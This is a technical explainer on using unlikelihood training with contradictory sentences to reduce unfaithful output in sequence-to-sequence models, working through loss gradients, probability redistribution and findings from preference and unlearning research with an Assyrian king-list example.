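# Unlikelihood training on contradictory sentences to reduce hallucination in sequence-to-sequence models

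## Why a model trained only on correct sentences still writes false ones

A sequence-to-sequence model is a neural network that takes in one string of text and writes another. Its encoder reads the source, and its decoder writes the output one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Google's T5 and Facebook's BART are familiar examples, and researchers have trained both to summarise news articles and describe tables. These are grounded generation tasks, in which a given source, such as a table, a document or the earlier part of a dialogue, must support everything in the output. The models write fluently, but some of their output contradicts the source or has no support in it. Researchers call such content hallucination, or unfaithful output.

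A model trained only on correct descriptions of tables can still write false ones, though one might expect otherwise. Unlikelihood training is one remedy. It trains the model on false sentences as well as correct ones, using a penalty to lower the probability of the false words.

(Encoder-decoder models are no longer the default kind. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, notes that decoder-only models, the type behind ChatGPT, have largely replaced them for general use, though they can still have an edge where input and output are clearly separate. Development continues all the same: *T5Gemma 2* (2025) describes a family of encoder-decoder models that Google built from the weights of a decoder-only one.)

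### How the model scores a sentence

Call the source $x$ and the output tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_N$. At each step the decoder assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the source and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of these steps:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. Maximum-likelihood fine-tuning takes a pre-trained model and a set of sources with human-written reference sentences, and adjusts $\theta$ to make the references more probable. In practice it minimises the negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

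$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

A reference token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gives it probability 0.9, and about 2.3 if the model gives it probability 0.1. During training, the decoder always continues the reference text, even where it would have written something else, which is called teacher forcing. The T5 paper, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), describes using this loss and teacher forcing for all its tasks, with greedy decoding (taking the most probable token at every step) after training.

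### Faithful to the source, or true of the world

An output is faithful if its source supports it and true if it matches the facts, so it can be one without the other. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, describe one model's summary of a BBC article about the choice of a Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The summary correctly placed the election in 2016, but the article did not mention the year, so the detail was true but unfaithful.

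The same paper introduced a distinction that most later work has kept. An intrinsic error misuses material from the source. For example, another summary of that article called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London, when the article described him only as the likely Labour rival. An extrinsic error adds material that the source does not contain, as when a third summary renamed the candidate, Zac Goldsmith, "Nigel". The annotators checked summaries of 500 articles and found one or both kinds of error in more than 70% of the summaries. Most of the errors were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were false as well as unsupported. These figures are for 2020 systems on a dataset that encourages models to add unsupported details.

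Researchers disagree about how strict to be about true but unsupported details. Maynez and colleagues would accept them in a summary if they make it better. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022), by Li, Wu and colleagues, counts any span that the source does not support as unfaithful. This stricter rule is the natural one for tables. An even stricter rule applies to one of the datasets in *R2D2* (2022), a system for describing tables by Nan, Flores and colleagues. The dataset pairs each table with a question, and a fact copied correctly from the table counts as unfaithful if it answers a different question.

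Research has since shifted towards whether models' output is true of the world. In *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish "input-conflicting" from "fact-conflicting" hallucination and observe that recent research on large language models deals mostly with the fact-conflicting kind. Training on sentences that contradict a table is meant to reduce the input-conflicting kind.

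### One wrong king

The running example of R2D2 is a table of early Assyrian kings. These are the rows that matter:

| King | Reign | Succession |
|---|---|---|
| Erishum I | c. 1905–1867 BC | Son of Ilu-shuma |
| Ikunum | c. 1867–1860 BC | Brother of Erishum I, son of Ilu-shuma |
| Sargon I | c. 1860–1821 BC | Son of Ikunum |
| Puzur-Ashur II | c. 1821–1813 BC | Son of Sargon I |
| Naram-Sin | c. 1813–1769 BC | Son of Puzur-Ashur II |

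With the table comes a question: whose son and successor was Sargon, and whose father and predecessor? The reference answer has Sargon as the son and successor of Ikunum and as "the father and predecessor of Puzur-Ashur II". Now replace the last name with Erishum I. The sentence is as fluent as before and every name in it still comes from the table, but Erishum was Sargon's uncle and had stopped reigning some seven years before Sargon began. That is an intrinsic error. (A second false version in the paper ends with Sargon II, whom the table does not list at all. There the name itself is extrinsic.)

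How differently does a model score the true sentence and the Erishum one? Up to the last name the two are identical, so in the difference of their log-probabilities everything before it cancels. Ignoring the full stop, what remains is

$$\log p_\theta(\text{Puzur-Ashur II} \mid \text{prefix}, x) - \log p_\theta(\text{Erishum I} \mid \text{prefix}, x)$$

Each name is several tokens long, so each term is a short sum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives the right name a probability of 0.5 and the wrong one 0.3, and that the rest of the sentence adds 5 to the loss. The true sentence then has a loss of 5.69 and the false one 6.20, which is a small difference for whole sentences. Greedy decoding would still pick the right king here, but only because his name has a slightly higher probability, and on another table the wrong name may be more probable. A system that samples from the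 probabilities would write Erishum three times in ten.

Nan and colleagues base their method on the argument that a model trained only on likelihood is also likely to generate the false sentence, because that sentence looks so much like the reference. They infer this from the wording and do not report the model's probabilities for the two sentences, so it is best taken as a reasonable assumption.

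### What the loss leaves out

Look again at the formula for $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$. Only the probability of the reference token appears in it. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, describe this as the absence of any direct penalty on the other tokens. "Direct" matters there, because the probabilities at each step must add up to one, and raising the reference token therefore has to lower something else. If $z_v$ is the raw score that the decoder gives to token $v$ before the scores become probabilities, and $y_t$ is the reference token, then the gradient of the loss at that step is

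$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_v} = p_v - \mathbb{1}[v = y_t]$$

So training does push Erishum down, in proportion to the probability the name already has, but it pushes down everything else by the same rule. If the decoder gives equal probability to the start of a harmless paraphrase ("his son Puzur-Ashur II") and to the start of "Erishum I", training pushes both down equally, because the loss does not distinguish a change in style from a falsehood.

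Training raises the probability of correct sentences about the training tables, but the model also has to write correctly about new tables. Only patterns that the examples share carry over, and the easiest to learn is presumably that a name from the column of kings follows "predecessor of". Learning this makes every king in the column more probable, including the wrong ones. Finding the right row is harder, and failing to find it adds loss on only a few tokens in a sentence the model otherwise predicts correctly.

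Hong and colleagues observed something similar when they fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small decoder-only model, on a dataset in which people had compared pairs of chatbot replies. They trained it only on the preferred reply from each pair. The probability of the rejected replies still rose along with that of the preferred ones, and some rejected replies ended up more probable than their preferred partners. This shows that training a model to imitate good text can make bad text of the same general kind more likely. It is only indirect evidence for the present case, because the replies in a pair differ in much more than one name and the people who ranked them were not checking them against a table.

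A theoretical result points the same way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider a model pre-trained on data with no errors in it at all. They compare writing with an easier task, which is to say whether a given statement is valid. Take a test set made half of valid statements and half of random errors, and turn the language model into a classifier: it accepts a statement if it gives it more than a certain probability. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of the test set that this classifier gets wrong ("iiv" is for "is it valid"), and $\text{err}$ the probability that the model generates an error when it writes. Then

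$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which they argue is small after pre-training. In words: a model whose own probabilities fail to separate true statements from false ones will write false ones, however clean its training data. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion piece, puts part of the difficulty down to the fact that the model sees only positive examples, with no statement labelled as false.

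This needs care when applied to tables. The paper's main examples are arbitrary facts such as birthdays, where there is no pattern to learn and each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one. In the Assyrian case, the input contains the answer, so the error is avoidable in principle. With one right name and five wrong ones, the term $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ also lowers the bound by 0.2, which weakens it considerably. The link between separating true sentences from false ones and writing true ones still seems the right way to think about the problem, and it suggests trying to give the model some labelled falsehoods.

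False sentences also have other causes. References often contain things that the source does not, and models learn to imitate that. Li and colleagues cite a count in which 76.9% of the human-written summaries in the BBC dataset had unfaithful content. Teacher forcing trains the decoder only on correct beginnings, but in use it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes, a mismatch called exposure bias. An encoder that represents the source badly will give any decoder wrong information. Fine-tuning can also make a model less accurate on facts it had already learned. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained models on unfamiliar facts, and accuracy on previously learned facts fell by about 15 percentage points, though that result concerns knowledge of the world and not faithfulness to a source.

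### How researchers score faithfulness

Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that an output shares with a human reference, so the Erishum sentence would score very well. In annotated news summaries that Li and colleagues report on, BLEU correlated at only 0.10 with human judgements of faithfulness. So researchers compare the output with the source instead. An entailment classifier estimates whether the output follows from the source. NLI-Acc, one of the main scores for R2D2, is the share of sentences that such a classifier accepts, though the classifier's reliability is a separate question. Question-answering metrics generate questions from the output, answer them from the source and check that the answers agree. Entity matching checks whether names in the output appear in the source. It catches Sargon II but misses Erishum I, unless researchers also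 compare the names with those in the reference.

All of these are usually checked against human judgments, which are less reliable than one would like. Li and colleagues cite a study of summaries in which agreement among three annotators was 0.58 on whether a summary was faithful and 0.39 on the type of error, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Current work relies heavily on language models as judges. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses them to check long answers against a document that the answering model was told to stick to. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) asked two judge models yes-or-no questions and compared their answers with human labels. The models were good at spotting omissions and could detect contradictions and wrong entities, but they did not detect unsupported elaboration.

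### Newer models still do it

Zhang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple in Japan Jobs's mentor had returned to. The model answered Eihei-ji, a temple the paragraphs never mentioned.

The October 2026 study by Priyanka and colleagues is more systematic than this single anecdote. Models had to turn small sets of facts, each in the form subject, relation, object, into sentences. The researchers chose datasets whose reference texts cover the given facts and add almost nothing, so bad references can explain little of what went wrong. They fine-tuned T5-large and a T5Gemma 2 model on these data and prompted several newer models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemma 4, with a few examples. People then labelled 220 outputs, from one fine-tuned and one prompted model on the same 110 inputs. The two models were unfaithful about equally often, but the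 prompted one tended to add details beyond the facts, while the fine-tuned one left facts out or corrupted them. According to the models used as judges, omissions and corruptions grew faster with input size for fine-tuned models than for prompted ones. The prompted models ran with reasoning off or at a minimum, so the result may not hold for models that are allowed to reason more.

Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, observed the wrong-king error directly. They used ToTTo, a set of Wikipedia tables that R2D2 also uses, and LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that fills in a masked text step by step instead of writing from left to right, so the formulas above don't apply to it as they stand. Light fine-tuning on 5,000 tables with correct descriptions gave the study's best BLEU score, 24.15.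 But with one example in the prompt, fine-tuning lowered the average entailment score against the table from 0.630 to 0.355. The researchers also read 30 outputs from each version and judged 14 faithful before fine-tuning and 8 after. In 12 of the 30 outputs after fine-tuning, the model had swapped one entity for another. Thirty outputs is a small sample, but the drop in entailment was statistically significant over a larger set.

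## The unlikelihood loss and what it does to the probabilities

The unlikelihood loss is a term added to ordinary likelihood training to penalize tokens marked as wrong. If the model gives such a token probability $p$, the penalty is $-\log(1-p)$, which is about 2.30 at $p = 0.9$, 0.60 at $p = 0.45$ and 0.01 at $p = 0.01$.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, proposed this loss and combined it with the usual one. At each step $t$ they take a set $\mathcal{C}^t$ of negative tokens and minimise

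$$\mathcal{L}^t = -\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}^t} \log\bigl(1 - p_\theta(c \mid y_{<t}, x)\bigr)$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the penalty counts, and $\alpha = 0$ gives back ordinary likelihood training. (Their models continued a text and had no separate source $x$, but adding one changes nothing in the mathematics.)

### First use: stopping models from repeating themselves

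In 2019, Welleck and colleagues used unlikelihood training to reduce repetition. Language models of the time often got stuck in loops under greedy decoding. One continuation in the paper lists the languages in a song's lyrics and then repeats "Portuguese" until it reaches the length limit. At each position, Welleck and colleagues used all the earlier words in the text as negatives, except the actual next word.

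Because of teacher forcing, training on this token-level loss never exposes the model to its own repetitive loops, so Welleck and colleagues added a sequence-level loss. The model generates 100 words from a 50-word prompt, and the loss applies the same penalty to every word in a phrase the model has already used. This loss has no likelihood term because the generated text has no reference. Welleck and colleagues mixed it about equally with ordinary updates, for 1,500 updates in all.

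The experiments used a 16-layer model trained on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words, and measured the share of four-word sequences in each continuation that were repeats. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts human text, so lower is better. Beam search is a decoding method that extends several candidate texts at once.

| Training | Repeats, greedy decoding | Repeats, beam search | Perplexity |
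|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | .442 | .523 | 25.64 |
| With token-level penalty | .283 | .336 | 26.91 |
| With sequence-level penalty | .137 | .019 | 25.42 |
| With both | .058 | .013 | 26.72 |
| Human text | .006 | | |

With both penalties, repeats under greedy decoding fell from .442 to .058 and perplexity rose by about one point. Crowdworkers preferred this model's continuations to the baseline's in 41 of 50 comparisons. They preferred the model trained with only the token-level penalty in 17 of 30, which could easily be chance.

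In an appendix experiment, Welleck and colleagues penalised a random 10% of the words that the model wrote, instead of repeated phrases. Repeats on the validation set fell from .429 to .253, compared with .130 when the penalty targeted repeats. So more than half of the improvement did not depend on choosing which words to penalise. This is presumably because greedy decoding picks the most probable word at each step, so penalising any of those words flattens a distribution that was too peaked. A claim that a penalty works because its negatives are false needs the same kind of control.

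Unlikelihood training also reduced repetition in later tests on pre-trained models, but with more problems. When Welleck and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with the sequence-level penalty, the repetition rate was .042, compared with .460 after ordinary fine-tuning. Perplexity rose from 15.82 to 18.49, a noticeably larger increase than in the main experiment. In *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) made the same comparison on the smallest GPT-2. Repetition fell from 50.9% to 33.9% with the token-level penalty and to 14.4% with both penalties. They had to cut the learning rate to a tenth of what the other methods used, because at the normal rate the model wrote strings of ungrammatical repeated words.

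Repetition is easier to correct than a factual error in one respect, because almost any other sensible word is an improvement after the ninth "Portuguese". In a description of the Assyrian kings, only one name can correctly follow "the father and predecessor of", so it matters a great deal which token gains probability when the wrong one loses it.

### What one step does to the scores

Take a single negative token with probability $p_{\text{neg}}$, and leave out the likelihood term for now. The softmax function, $p_v = e^{z_v} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$, turns the raw scores, or logits, into probabilities, so changing one logit changes every probability:

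$$\frac{\partial p_{\text{neg}}}{\partial z_{\text{neg}}} = p_{\text{neg}}(1 - p_{\text{neg}}), \qquad \frac{\partial p_{\text{neg}}}{\partial z_i} = -\,p_i\, p_{\text{neg}} \quad (i \neq \text{neg})$$

The derivative of $-\log(1 - p_{\text{neg}})$ with respect to $p_{\text{neg}}$ is $1/(1 - p_{\text{neg}})$. Multiplying the two gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}}{\partial z_{\text{neg}}} = p_{\text{neg}}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}}{\partial z_i} = -\,p_i\,\frac{p_{\text{neg}}}{1 - p_{\text{neg}}}$$

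A gradient descent step on the unlikelihood loss lowers the negative token's logit in proportion to $p_{\text{neg}}$ and raises every other logit in proportion to its own token's probability. The increases add up to exactly the size of the decrease.

Suppose the model has just written "predecessor of" and gives a probability of 0.40 to the right king, 0.45 to the wrong king that the loss penalises, 0.10 to another wrong king and 0.05 to everything else, treated here as one token. These numbers are again invented. The factor $p_{\text{neg}}/(1 - p_{\text{neg}})$ is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. The table shows the push on each logit from the unlikelihood loss, from the likelihood loss, and from the two together with $\alpha = 1$.

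| Token | Probability | Unlikelihood | Likelihood | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right king | 0.40 | +0.33 | +0.60 | +0.93 |
| Wrong king, penalised | 0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.90 |
| Another wrong king | 0.10 | +0.08 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| The rest | 0.05 | +0.04 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The likelihood loss alone pushes the wrong king down by 0.45. At this position, the penalty adds a second push of the same size, and in general the total is $p_{\text{neg}}(1 + \alpha)$. A harmless paraphrase with the same probability would not get the second push, so the penalty adds a distinction that likelihood training lacks.

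Penalizing the rival also weakens the downward push on the other wrong king's logit, from 0.10 under likelihood training alone to 0.02. If the rival's probability were above $1/(1+\alpha)$, the push would change sign and the other wrong king's logit would rise, even with the likelihood term in place. This threshold is 0.5 for $\alpha = 1$ and falls as $\alpha$ grows, reaching 0.25 at $\alpha = 3$.

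Penalising several wrong tokens at once helps with this but brings a complication. As Jiang and colleagues show, the downward push on a negative $c$ then becomes

$$p_c\Bigl(1 - \sum_{c' \neq c} \frac{p_{c'}}{1 - p_{c'}}\Bigr)$$

where the sum runs over the other negatives. Penalise one king at 0.60 and another at 0.10, and the bracket for the second king is $1 - 1.5$, so the penalty meant to lower his logit raises it by 0.05. Jiang and colleagues treat this as a serious defect. It looks milder in practice, at least for tables. The likelihood term pushes the same logit down by 0.10, and the reversal ends once the first king drops below one half. With a long list of negatives, such as every earlier word in a text, the sum can exceed 1 without any single one being that probable.

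Their alternative is a loss on the difference between the right and wrong logits, $\log(1 + \sum_c e^{z_c - z_{\text{right}}})$. In the four-token example, it raises the right king's logit by 0.53, lowers the wrong king's by 0.53, and leaves the other two unchanged. On Wikitext-103, it cut repeats to 0.8%, below the human rate, but perplexity on short texts rose from 25.95 to 64.01.

### Why the penalty fades

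A more obvious way to make a token less likely is to reverse ordinary training, minimising $\log p_{\text{neg}}$ instead of $-\log p_{\text{neg}}$. This is called gradient ascent because it moves up the gradient of the usual loss. Researchers use it mostly for unlearning, which means removing private or dangerous material from a trained model. It pushes the negative token's logit down by $1 - p_{\text{neg}}$ and every other logit up by $p_i$.

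| Probability of the wrong token | Push from unlikelihood | Push from gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Unlikelihood training pushes hard against a mistake the model is likely to make, and barely at all once the mistake has become unlikely. Gradient ascent does the reverse, pushing gently against a likely mistake and hardest when there is nothing left to correct. The unlikelihood loss approaches zero as $p_{\text{neg}}$ does, so lowering the probability further gains little. Gradient ascent minimizes $\log p_{\text{neg}}$, which has no lower limit, and *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that the model can always improve its score by pushing the probability closer to zero.

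The difference between gradient ascent and unlikelihood grows over several steps. In a vocabulary of two words that both start at probability 0.5, ten steps of size 1 applied directly to the logits reduce the wrong word's probability to about one in a hundred million under gradient ascent, but only to about 0.05 under unlikelihood. The smaller reduction is a strength but also a weakness, since a system that samples would still write the wrong word one time in twenty. In the long run, the word's probability under unlikelihood falls only as fast as one over the number of steps.

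The large updates from this extra pushing disturb the model's other predictions, because all of them use the same parameters. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to make Llama 3.2 1B forget certain people. When asked what one man's parents did for a living, the model repeated the word "always" hundreds of times. They also describe a repair, weighted gradient ascent, which multiplies each token's term by a power of its current probability. If the power is 1 and the weight is treated as a constant, the push becomes $p_{\text{neg}}(1 - p_{\text{neg}})$. For small probabilities this is almost exactly the unlikelihood push, so the unlearning literature has arrived, by a different method, at a push that fades in much the same way as the token becomes less likely.

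### Where the freed probability goes

The probability that the penalised king loses goes to the other tokens. In the four-token example, one step of the unlikelihood loss alone, again with a step size of 1 (far larger than in real training), lowers the penalised king from 0.45 to 0.29 and raises the right king from 0.40 to 0.55. The other wrong king rises only from 0.100 to 0.108. The right king held 73% of the probability outside the penalised king and received about 94% of what the penalised king lost. Likely tokens gain more because the loss raises their logits more, and because the same logit increase adds more to a large probability than to a small one.

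The right king became the most likely answer only because it started at 0.40, since the loss contains no information about which king is right. If the second wrong king had started at 0.40 and the right king at 0.10, the same arithmetic would have raised the wrong king to 0.55 and the right one to only 0.108, and the penalty would have replaced one error with another.

The likelihood term prevents this. With both losses and $\alpha = 1$, the first step in the swapped case raises the right king from 0.10 to 0.31 and the second wrong king from 0.40 to 0.43. After another step they are at 0.57 and 0.27. This matters if training is short, because a single step would only change the model's most probable answer from one wrong king to another.

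The likelihood term can help only where the reference sentence supplies a correct token for the same preceding words. The reference does this at the first token of the wrong name, because the true and false sentences are identical up to that point. But once "Erishum" is in the text, there is no reference for the next token, so penalizing "I" may make "II" more likely.

### What research on negative gradients adds

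Much of what researchers know about lowering probabilities through training comes from work on direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method for fine-tuning chatbots. DPO takes pairs of replies to the same prompt and widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies. Its term for the rejected reply acts like gradient ascent, with a weight that shrinks as the gap grows. None of the studies below tested the unlikelihood loss, so which of their findings apply to it can only be inferred from the formulas.

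Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, tracked the probabilities of many kinds of reply while training models of up to 2.8 billion parameters with DPO. Nearly all of these replies became less probable, including the preferred ones. The lost probability moved to whichever token was already most probable at each position, which they call the squeezing effect. The total log-probability of those top tokens, measured along the preferred replies, rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data.

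To explain this, they analysed a simple classifier with a softmax output and fixed input features. A gradient-ascent step always lowers the probability of the negative and raises that of the most likely other option. The effect on the remaining options depends on the negative's initial probability. In a demonstration with 50 classes, penalising the most likely class moved its probability to the other likely classes and barely changed the rest. When the negative had a probability of about 0.00001, the top class gained and every other class fell, even ones that had been fairly likely. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same simplified model and notes that several of the effects seen in it also appear when real language models are fine-tuned. In reinforcement learning, *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from tokens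 to whole sequences, where pushing down improbable sequences concentrates the distribution on the most probable ones.

Each unlikelihood push equals the gradient-ascent push times $p_{\text{neg}}/(1 - p_{\text{neg}})$, so a single-token unlikelihood step is a gradient-ascent step of a different length. Ren and Sutherland's two guarantees hold for steps of any length, so both also apply to unlikelihood. The probability of the penalised "king" falls, and the probability of the most likely remaining option rises, whether or not that option is true.

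Unlikelihood training mostly avoids the damage that gradient ascent does by penalising improbable tokens. At a probability of 0.00001, gradient ascent pushes with almost full force, and unlikelihood with about a hundred-thousandth of that. Two studies of preference training support the idea that such damping helps. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which covers models that read images as well as text, traces squeezing to "easy" negatives, whose gradients DPO often fails to shrink enough. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports that a softer push on the rejected reply markedly reduces the effect. Ren and Sutherland addressed squeezing differently, by first training the model to imitate both the rejected and the preferred replies so that the negatives were no longer improbable when DPO began. After four passes of DPO, one AI judge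 preferred the resulting model's answers 69% of the time and another 60%.

Damping does not help when the penalty misses the token the model is likely to hallucinate. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) considers a vision-language model whose most likely next token is a hallucination. If the training negatives come from elsewhere and do not include that token, it keeps a high probability after training. The unlikelihood formula gives the same result. In the original example, penalising only the wrong king with probability 0.10 gives the wrong king with probability 0.45 an upward push of 0.05, slightly more than the right king's 0.04.

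Training may also lower the probability of the right answer. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and they produced it with just one prompt and one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small language model, to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability. In a larger experiment, they tried to use DPO to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often, but its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. For most prompts, both replies in the pair were refusals, so training against one of them made the model less likely to refuse in general.

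The push table above cannot show this, because it treats each logit as free to move by itself. In a real model the logit of token $i$ is the product $W_i \cdot h$ of a vector for that token and a hidden state $h$ that all tokens share. Working the unlikelihood gradient through to $h$ gives a step of

$$\Delta h = \eta\, p_{\text{neg}} \left( \bar{W} - W_{\text{neg}} \right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{W}$ is the average vector of the other tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The hidden state moves away from the wrong name. If the right name's vector points more in the direction of the wrong name than of that average, its logit goes down too. Two Assyrian kings may well have similar vectors. The danger is greatest when the right king is improbable, because he then contributes little to the average.

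So displacement can happen under unlikelihood as well, but the full loss has a safeguard that plain DPO lacks. DPO is satisfied if the wrong answer falls faster than the right one, even when both collapse. Under the combined loss, a right token at 0.01 would cost 4.6 and receive an upward push on its logit close to the maximum. Razin and colleagues tried the equivalent repair on DPO by adding a likelihood term, and it stopped the fall in refusals, although removing the most similar pairs from the data raised refusals further. Contradictory sentences differ from the true ones by design in only a word or two, so that second option is hardly available. (Razin and colleagues did find that the number of differing words was a poor predictor of displacement. Similarity of the model's hidden states predicted it well.)

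Even a penalty that fades can change only the wording and leave the meaning intact. Li, Wang and colleagues tested negative preference optimisation, an unlearning method whose penalty weakens once a text has become improbable. In one of their examples, a model was trained to forget that an author writes in English. The probability of the original sentence fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model answered "She mainly writes in English" instead. Similarly, a model trained not to write "predecessor of Erishum I" might write "whom Erishum I succeeded". Li, Wang and colleagues propose penalising the model's own most confident alternatives along with the target. That makes sense when every likely answer reveals the fact to be forgotten. For the table of kings it would be a mistake, because the most confident alternative to Erishum may be the correct answer, Puzur-Ashur II.

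## Which words of a false sentence are penalised

A program can find repeated words by looking back over the text, but it needs the source to find false ones. "Puzur-Ashur II" is the right name for one table and question and wrong for another. Researchers who use the unlikelihood loss against falsehoods therefore have to supply a source with every negative sentence. They also have to choose whether to penalise the whole sentence or only the words that make it false.

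In *Understanding by Understanding Not*, Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021) tested whether a source is needed, using BERT, a model that fills in blanks and often ignores the word "not". BERT's first choice for completing both "iOS is developed by" and "iOS is not developed by" was "Apple". The researchers used a program to negate sentences from Wikipedia, and the unlikelihood loss penalised one word in each, such as "soul" in "Humans do not have a rational soul". A negated sentence may well be true, so they placed the original sentence before it as a reference for it to contradict. BERT's average error rate on negated facts fell from 9% to 4%, with almost no change on ordinary facts. Without the reference, the method did badly on both.

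### Penalising every word

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) introduced the whole-sentence approach in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*. They used a sequence-to-sequence chat model pre-trained on about 2.2 billion examples from Reddit. Their negative examples came from Dialogue NLI, a dataset of sentence pairs taken mostly from conversations in which each speaker has a short character description. Crowdworkers had tagged the sentences with simple structured facts, called triples. The dataset's creators compared these triples to determine whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or is neutral.

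Li and colleagues treated the first sentence as the source and the second as the reply. They trained the model with likelihood on about 310,000 replies that were neutral or followed from the source, and with unlikelihood on 110,000 replies that contradicted it, penalising every token of the contradictory replies. They then measured the perplexity of unseen replies and how often the model gave an acceptable reply a lower perplexity than a contradictory one.

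| Reply | Perplexity, likelihood only | Perplexity, with unlikelihood | Preferred to a contradiction, likelihood only | Preferred, with unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows from the source, same conversation | 8.54 | 9.1 | 72% | 96% |
| Follows from the source, by triples only | 17.5 | 26.6 | 41% | 85% |
| Neutral | 36.7 | 39.4 | 18% | 78% |
| Contradictory | 12.5 | 248.9 | | |

A perplexity of 12.5 means that the model gave each token a probability of about 8% on average (the geometric mean). The likelihood model gave contradictions a much higher average probability per token than neutral replies, and its accuracy in choosing between the two was far below chance. Li and colleagues attribute this to the many words that a contradiction shares with the sentence it contradicts. After unlikelihood training, the average probability per token in a contradiction was about 0.4%.

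The effect was smaller with whole conversations as the source. The perplexity of contradictions rose from 35.9 to 63.5, and the model ranked neutral replies above contradictions 69.8% of the time, up from 36.8%.

All of these tests score sentences that the researchers supplied. They show that the model learned to rank contradictions below acceptable replies, but not that it writes fewer contradictions itself. Li and colleagues report no test of contradictions in replies that the model generates freely.

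Although the penalty covered every word, the model partly learned which ones mattered. One source in the paper ends with "I do not like running though." Training raised the perplexity of "I love running" from 25.5 to 226.9 and lowered that of "I despise running" from 29.9 to 9.4. Both replies start with "I", which has the same probability in each because the source is the same, so the whole gap comes from the later words. When the speaker did like running, the preference was reversed, so the model had not simply learned to avoid "love".

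In a longer example, the penalty seems less confined to the false word. The speaker mentions working in real estate for 12 years, and the contradictory reply copies the sentence but changes the number to fifteen. Its perplexity rose from 3.1 to 17.6. For a sentence of about 18 tokens, that adds roughly 31 to the total loss. If "fifteen" alone accounted for the increase, it would have become tens of trillions of times less probable, which is hard to believe because the penalty weakens as a word becomes less probable. Training probably also lowered the probability of the correct words around it.

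Researchers have since used unlikelihood training on other kinds of wrong output. *Unlikelihood Tuning on Negative Samples Amazingly Improves Zero-Shot Translation* (2023) lists uses of it in visual dialogue and information retrieval, and applies the loss to translations into the wrong language.

### Why near-copies make this worse

Suppose that a correct word appears at the same place in a true sentence and in its false copy, after the same words. The true sentence adds $-\log p$ to the loss and the false one adds $-\alpha\log(1-p)$. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives

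$$-\frac{1}{p} + \frac{\alpha}{1-p} = 0, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the best probability for a word that is certainly right is 0.5. The sentence about Sargon has 20 words before the final name. If each were one token at probability 0.5, the model would write this correct beginning about once in a million attempts. Real training would push the model in this direction but stop well short of that point.

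The conflict was milder for Li and colleagues because they had nearly three acceptable replies for each contradictory one, and a conversation can continue in many ways. Perplexity on ordinary dialogue rose only from 11.4 to 11.9, so penalising whole sentences does not necessarily ruin a model. There are fewer ways to describe a table, and when a negative differs from the reference by one name, training both rewards and penalises almost every correct word.

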